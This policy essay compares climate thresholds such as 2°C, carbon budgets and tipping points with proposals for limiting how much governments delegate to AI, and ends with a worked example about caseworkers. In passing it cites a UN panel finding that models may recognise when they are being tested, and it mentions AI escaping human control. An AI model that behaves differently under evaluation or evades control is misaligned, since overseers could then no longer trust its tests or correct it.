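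Both measures describe the model but not how much people have handed over to it. One country could use a model to check forms while another let the same model decide prison sentences. The condition is the more useful part of Pachocki's proposal for human influence. A government could likewise agree to delegate more work to AI only after showing that its staff could still find the system's errors and take the work back.

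### Should there be red lines on delegation?

Some experts have already proposed red lines on what people may delegate to AI. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines in London, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises their ideas, not all of which had full support. AI could recommend actions in power grids, water systems and large financial services, but could never carry them out without a human. It could not decide criminal sanctions or other life-altering legal matters. Anyone materially affected by an AI-driven decision would have a right to challenge it.

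The campaign reports that six areas of risk came up at all its workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The London group also discussed control of infrastructure and the role of AI in courts, which are not among the six.

One argument for red lines on delegating decisions to AI is that delegation can be a discrete act. A court either lets an AI system impose a prison sentence or it doesn't, so a single case can show a breach and nobody has to measure society's total loss of influence. Even rivals can accept such a line, as the United States and China did when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

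These lines may also be easier to comply with than lines on behaviour. According to the article on the OECD's website, developers of many current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will never cross a behavioural line. But a government can keep a model from sentencing defendants without understanding how the model works internally, by writing the rule into law and into its contracts with suppliers. The London group thought procurement and sector-specific rules were more promising in the near term than a universal treaty.

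One argument against these red lines is that people could obey them and still lose the influence the rules were meant to protect. A judge who signs 60 AI-drafted criminal sentences in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, and may come to approve them by habit. The Future Society reports that it will always be difficult to verify whether a human reviewer is only rubber-stamping. Inspectors could check workloads and plant errors in the drafts, but a treaty that required this would be far more intrusive than a simple ban.

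Most delegation to AI is also useful, whereas a red line is supposed to mark something unacceptable in all circumstances. A country with few judges might reasonably let AI settle small claims. Requiring a human to approve every action on a power grid could make the grid less safe, because some faults need a response within a second. Governments might also reject red lines that slow their economies or weaken their armed forces, and claim that superficial oversight is enough.

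Contested red lines could also reduce support for the campaign's urgent ones. The organisers left out "extinction" to keep signatories, and a ban on AI judges might drive away some of the same people. Not every line needs a treaty, because the free-rider problem is much weaker for courts than for weapons.

The strongest candidates for international lines are therefore decisions to launch nuclear weapons or to kill. Guterres has called for human control of both, and for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Criminal sentencing and the right to appeal to a human are better suited to national law, which other countries could copy. Even together, these lines would permit most delegation, since AI could take over hiring, lending, budgeting and the drafting of laws without crossing them. The minimum levels of human participation that RAND's researchers suggest could cover more of it, but governments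 would have to agree on a level for each domain.

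## What the cases share and where the comparison with AI breaks down

On the five questions, the six climate thresholds and four proposals for AI compare as follows:

| Threshold | What people measure | Who chose the value | Evidence | After a breach | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 treaty | Greenhouse gas concentration | Nobody; governments left it open | None for a particular level | No definite level to breach | Its review led to Kyoto |
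| 2°C | Long-term global temperature | German advisers, then the EU and the UN's members | Past temperatures plus an allowance | No penalty | Current policies lead to 2.8°C |
| Tipping elements | Warming, for each element | Nobody; scientists estimate it | Models, observations, past climates | The change sustains itself | Scientists dispute whether reefs have tipped |
| Planetary boundaries | Separate variables for nine processes | Scientists | Estimated danger zones | No legal duty | Seven of nine are over the limit |
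| Carbon budget | Total CO2 emitted | Follows from a chosen limit and probability | Near-linear link with warming | The odds of staying within the limit worsen | Three and a half years left for 1.5°C |
| 1.5°C | Long-term global temperature | Island states pressed for it; all governments accepted it | The main study came afterwards | Courts use it to judge governments' efforts | UNEP expects the world to pass it |
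| Human participation | Humans in decisive coalitions | Nobody yet | A mathematical model | Not specified | No trial yet |
| Cap on AI advice | Accuracy of the advice | Nobody yet | A mathematical model | A temporary moratorium | No trial yet |
| Red lines | Specific acts | Scientists and campaigners propose them | Judgement and recent incidents | Not specified | No agreed list |
| Training compute | Operations used in training | The EU and California | A rough link with capability | Extra duties for developers | California's level misses most of Anthropic's 2026 models |

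Except for tipping elements, every climate threshold requires someone to judge how much harm is acceptable, and none carries an automatic penalty. But all six use quantities that scientists could already measure, whereas no AI proposal yet measures the right thing well. Training compute has a standard unit but is a poor guide to human influence. Counting the humans in decisive coalitions comes closer to what matters, but nobody has tested it on a real institution.

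In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren says the most striking similarity between the AI safety and climate debates is that both centre on a point of no return. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent a career on climate, treats this as a mistake that AI safety could repeat. Many people came to imagine 1.5°C as a cliff edge, so campaigners struggled to explain why all was not lost when warming passed it in 2024. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that any specific limit on AI would be arbitrary, as 2°C is. The one real threshold would be the point at which AI could escape human control, and nobody knows where that is. These are good reasons to describe an AI limit honestly, as a choice within a range, but weaker reasons to have no limit, since the 2°C limit was useful despite being partly arbitrary.

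### One temperature and many kinds of influence

Climate scientists can measure the climate with thermometers, satellites and ice cores. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, calls this advantage "legibility" and finds no equivalent for AI.

Better instruments would solve only part of the problem, because people also disagree about what counts as influence. Governments argue about how much warming to accept, but they agree on what a degree is. Suppose an AI system takes over school admissions and more children get their first choice. One parent feels she has gained influence because she got what she wanted, while another feels he has lost it because nobody at the school can change a decision any more. More data would not settle which of them is right. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that any assessment involves judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose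 interests count.

Governments may also have a stake in how AI risk is defined. Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk*, an opinion piece, argues that countries now compete over that definition, whereas climate change has measurable indicators. A country that had automated its courts but not its factories would presumably prefer a measure based on jobs, because it would make the country's own risk look lower.

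*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) attempts a single measure. It defines a person's power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, then combines everyone's power into one total for an AI system to increase. However, it does not examine people's ability to affect the power of others, as they do by voting, striking and campaigning, so the total omits much of what citizens would lose.

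The lack of a common measure makes a single worldwide threshold for human influence much harder to set. But governments don't need a total, since they could set separate limits, as the planetary boundaries do. The lack of a common measure matters less for a limit on one public service, where people may be able to agree on what they can't do without.

### Thresholds that move when people hear about them

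Ice melts at the same temperature whatever people believe about it, but beliefs can change how a social system behaves. Jedlička (2026) illustrates this with a bank run in *Why do we need social singularity?* If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails.

Suppose a government announces that hospitals become dangerously dependent on AI once doctors make fewer than half of all diagnoses. Students might avoid a profession that seems to be disappearing, and hospitals would reach the threshold sooner. Managers might treat 50% as safe and cut staff until doctors made only half of diagnoses. Doctors might strike when their share fell to 60%, which would keep hospitals from reaching the threshold. The threshold could also move, because hospitals that responded by teaching nurses to diagnose could manage safely with fewer doctors.

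Jedlička mainly objects that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe feedbacks that make matters worse but leave out those that would slow the process. He expects organised resistance, like English textile workers' breaking of power looms in 1811–1812 and union strikes over AI in the creative industries. He suggests that the most consequential disruptions may come from people's expectation of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself. He also expects Europe, the United States and China to follow different paths, which would make a single global threshold less useful.

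He is right that a society can notice what is happening and push back. But his examples are only partly reassuring. He concedes that machine-breaking often worked only briefly, and a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, and an agreed threshold could help people decide when to begin.

Human behaviour adds uncertainty to climate change as well as AI, so the contrast between them is smaller than it first appears. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter on uncertainty in world politics, quotes the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who says that "people are the greatest uncertainty in climate change". People determine how much CO2 they emit, but not how much warming each tonne causes, which depends on physics. With AI, people's reactions affect both how much they delegate and how much harm the delegation does.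 That makes it harder to set a lasting numerical threshold, so governments would have to review any value regularly.

### When the judges use AI

Climate scientists can measure temperature accurately even as the climate warms, but growing dependence on AI could make that dependence harder to measure. A parliament trying to find out whether it had become too dependent on AI might use AI to collect and summarise the evidence. If its staff could no longer check the summary, parliament would have little reason to trust the answer.

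*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly warns that people in armed forces might not detect small losses of control until they had already ceded their authority. It suggests that researchers might spot the trend earlier by following the same systems over time. Outside experts face difficulties too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026), from the UN's new expert body, finds that AI companies largely design their own safety tests, that models may recognise when someone is testing them, and that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up.

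Climate science now faces this problem too. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues explain in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* that the IPCC must decide how much to use AI to find studies, draft assessments and communicate the results. AI is attractive because the IPCC's last full assessment involved more than 700 authors and ran to about 8,000 pages. But the IPCC exists to give governments a shared account of the facts, and that becomes harder if political groups can generate rival assessments from the same studies, or if a chatbot explains the same finding differently each time.

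This weakens the contrast but doesn't solve the problem. If an AI summary is wrong about an ice sheet, scientists can go back and measure the ice. The nearest equivalent for human influence is a trial without AI, such as having inspectors watch whether a tax office copes for a week with its AI systems switched off. The inspectors could come from a country that has delegated less to AI. When the people judging a threshold depend on AI, the threshold should rely on something that people can check for themselves.

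Commentators also disagree about who should assess the evidence. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman calls for a body led by computer scientists and researchers instead of political appointees. CEI, an American free-market think tank, calls a similar proposal a "historic mistake" in *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence* and points to criticism of the IPCC's reports. Bremer and Wagner, who are sympathetic to the model, write in *A Model at its Limits* that the IPCC arguably faces an identity crisis.

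Like the IPCC, the UN's AI panel aims to inform policy without prescribing it. The UN (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel could improve the evidence, but governments would still have to choose the threshold.

### Unwanted emissions and wanted delegation

CO2 is an unwanted by-product of driving, so a driver who switches to an electric car can make the same journeys without it. Someone who hands a task to AI usually wants to stop doing it, so delegating less means giving up part of the benefit. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, and expects the argument for restraint to be far harder to make about AI. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* generally finds the comparison helpful, but suggests that nuclear non-proliferation may be a better model here. Clean energy can be cheaper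 than fossil fuels, but safe AI is unlikely to become cheaper than unsafe AI.

Competition makes the benefit even harder to refuse. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI working alone. If the most efficient teams are those whose members simply follow the AI, they may win the work even when their output no longer reflects human values.

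People who delegate decisions to AI mostly want good decisions, made quickly. They rarely want to lose the ability to take the work back, so that loss is a by-product, much as CO2 is a by-product of burning fossil fuels. Preventing it costs money but need not cancel most of the benefit. If AI could replace 1,000 caseworkers whose wages total €50 million a year, keeping 250 of them handling cases to maintain their skills would cost €12.5 million, and the government would still save three-quarters of the wage bill.

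There is some evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. The UN panel reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15% in relative terms in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Findings from two countries cannot establish the cause of this difference, but they suggest that adopting AI does not by itself determine how much people lose.

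A cap on AI use would therefore be harder to agree on than a cap on emissions. A minimum level of human capacity would be easier to defend than a cap on use, because people could keep most of what they gain from delegating to AI.

### Few developers and many users

AI looks easier to govern than emissions in that far fewer actors are involved. *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI companies and "a dozen or two states that matter". Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, likewise finds no direct climate parallel to the concentration of advanced computing power. India, Russia and Brazil all contribute to emissions, but he thinks they are unlikely ever to dominate AI. The UN panel's figures support this view. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, so two countries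 accounted for 88%.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the opposite, that AI involves more diverse actors than climate change. Both claims can be true if one refers to developing AI and the other to using it. Few companies can train the most advanced models, but any bank, hospital or ministry can use one, and people gradually lose influence through that use. Fossil fuels are similar, in that there are far fewer oil wells than cars.

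The small number of developers makes limits on training and model behaviour easier to enforce, at least for now. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, who warn that such controls become less feasible as the number of developers grows. Having few developers helps less with limits on delegation, because regulators would have to inspect thousands of users. Public services are the exception, because the government is the user and can enforce a limit through its own budgets and contracts.

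Concentration also gives a few companies great control over the rules, including their own risk thresholds. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that even the UN panel describes AI as though nobody had built it, whereas the IPCC regularly states that human activity is warming the planet. His criticism is useful for designing thresholds. For example, a report that AI drafts 40% of court rulings should also name the ministry that bought the system and the company that supplied it, because they can change course.

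### Decades for climate, perhaps years for AI

Perlo notes that governments held 21 rounds of climate talks before they reached the Paris Agreement, and he doubts they will have as much time with AI. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls AI "climate change on steroids". The greatest climate risks are decades or centuries away, but some experts expect catastrophic risks from AI within several years. The article uses the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify strong policies before anyone knows the odds. That argument supports acting early but does not identify a threshold.

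Many of those short forecasts concern a sudden disaster. A gradual loss of influence could take longer, because organisations are slow to change. The UN panel notes that electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised productivity, since owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. High costs, uncertain returns and resistance slow the adoption of AI too. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. User numbers are a poor measure of dependence, but such rapid growth shows how little physical construction adoption requires.

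Governments can save time by borrowing methods that climate scientists took years to develop, such as the expert rounds behind the "burning embers" diagrams, but the IPCC's timetable is too slow for AI. According to Buck and colleagues, an IPCC assessment cycle lasts five to seven years, and an agency could go from using no AI to relying on it almost completely between two reports. Chatonsky suggests an assessment every six months.

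*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023) recommends patiently building organisations and political support before trying to solve the main problem. That advice is still sensible for organisations but riskier for thresholds, because the UN panel finds that improvements in AI may be accelerating. The shorter timescale mainly changes the form of a threshold. Governments would need to set provisional values, review them often, and automatically pause further delegation if a review came late.

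### Benefit decisions handed to AI over five years

Suppose a government employs 1,000 caseworkers to decide a million benefit claims a year. Over five years it gives AI the simple renewals, then new claims, then cases with conflicting medical evidence, and lets caseworkers go at each stage. Mistakes become rarer and claimants wait days instead of months. Sienicki and Sienicki warn of this pattern, in which delegations that are each reasonable on their own combine to weaken the institutions that people use to challenge decisions and change the arrangement.

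If the government changed its mind, it would need to train new staff. Assume that the remaining caseworkers and their recruits can double the workforce every year.

| End of year | Claims decided by AI | Caseworkers left | Time to rebuild a staff of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 850 | 3 months |
| 2 | 40% | 600 | 9 months |
| 3 | 65% | 350 | 18 months |
| 4 | 85% | 150 | 2.7 years |
| 5 | 97% | 30 | 5.1 years |

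A panel of three decides appeals by majority vote. The government gives the same AI model one seat in the fourth year and a second in the fifth. In the fourth year, the government also scraps the old computer system that people used to decide claims.

A rule against "dangerous" reliance on AI that didn't define "dangerous" would let critics demand a review. But ministers could point to fewer mistakes and faster payments, and nobody could show that they had broken the rule.

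A rule that any group able to decide a case must include a human would give warnings at very different times depending on where it applied. If it covered individual claims, the government would break it on the first day, when AI approved its first renewal. If it covered appeals, the government would comply until the fifth year, when the two AI members of a panel could outvote the remaining human. Neither date is closely connected to whether people could still take the work back. A red line guaranteeing a human on every appeal panel would never give a warning.

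A negotiated limit of 50% on AI's share of decisions would take effect early in the third year, with about 500 caseworkers left. This would be in time, but partly by luck. A government could reach the same limit without the danger if it kept all 1,000 caseworkers in practice. Another could stay below 50% on paper throughout, even if AI drafted every decision and a few officials just signed them.

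A budget for the total number of delegated decisions would not track how many caseworkers remained. A budget for hard-to-reverse steps would work better because it would include the scrapping of the old computer system, but its warning would come in the fourth year, when few experienced staff were left.

There might also be a tipping threshold, though nobody would know in advance where it lay. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that once human capacity falls below a critical level, institutions no longer find it worthwhile to rebuild it. In his simulation this happens after 15–20 years, or 25–35 years with some common safeguards. Those dates depend on values he assumed, so they are not forecasts. The mechanism is plausible here, since in year five ministers would face more than five years of training costs before people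 could handle every claim.

A precautionary boundary on the number of practised caseworkers gives the most useful warning. Suppose parliament decides that people must be able to take back all the work within two years. If the workforce can double every year, the government needs at least 250 caseworkers. If it can grow by only 60% a year, the minimum is

$$\frac{1000}{1.6^2} \approx 391$$

The uncertain zone therefore runs from 250 to roughly 400, and the boundary should be set at 400. The government would cross that boundary late in the third year, when it could probably still recover within two years.

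Even this warning would be brief, because at the planned pace the number of caseworkers would fall from 400 to 250 in about eight months. An annual report could miss the whole zone, so officials would have to count every month or two, or compare the staffing plan with the boundary before each new stage. They would also have to check that the 400 still knew the job, because a ministry could meet the minimum with people who had not decided a claim in years. An unannounced week without AI would test this, and the inspectors would not need AI to judge the result.

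The UN panel says that human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement with concrete expectations for intervention and reversibility. Recovery time could be one such measure for a single office, but the estimate would be too short if many agencies automated together, because they might all be counting on the same former caseworkers and recruits.

The two-year target is still a political choice, like the half-degree that WBGU added to its temperature limit. If parliament accepted a five-year recovery instead, the same cautious calculation would put the boundary at about 95 caseworkers. The warning would come midway through the fifth year, after nine in ten caseworkers had gone.
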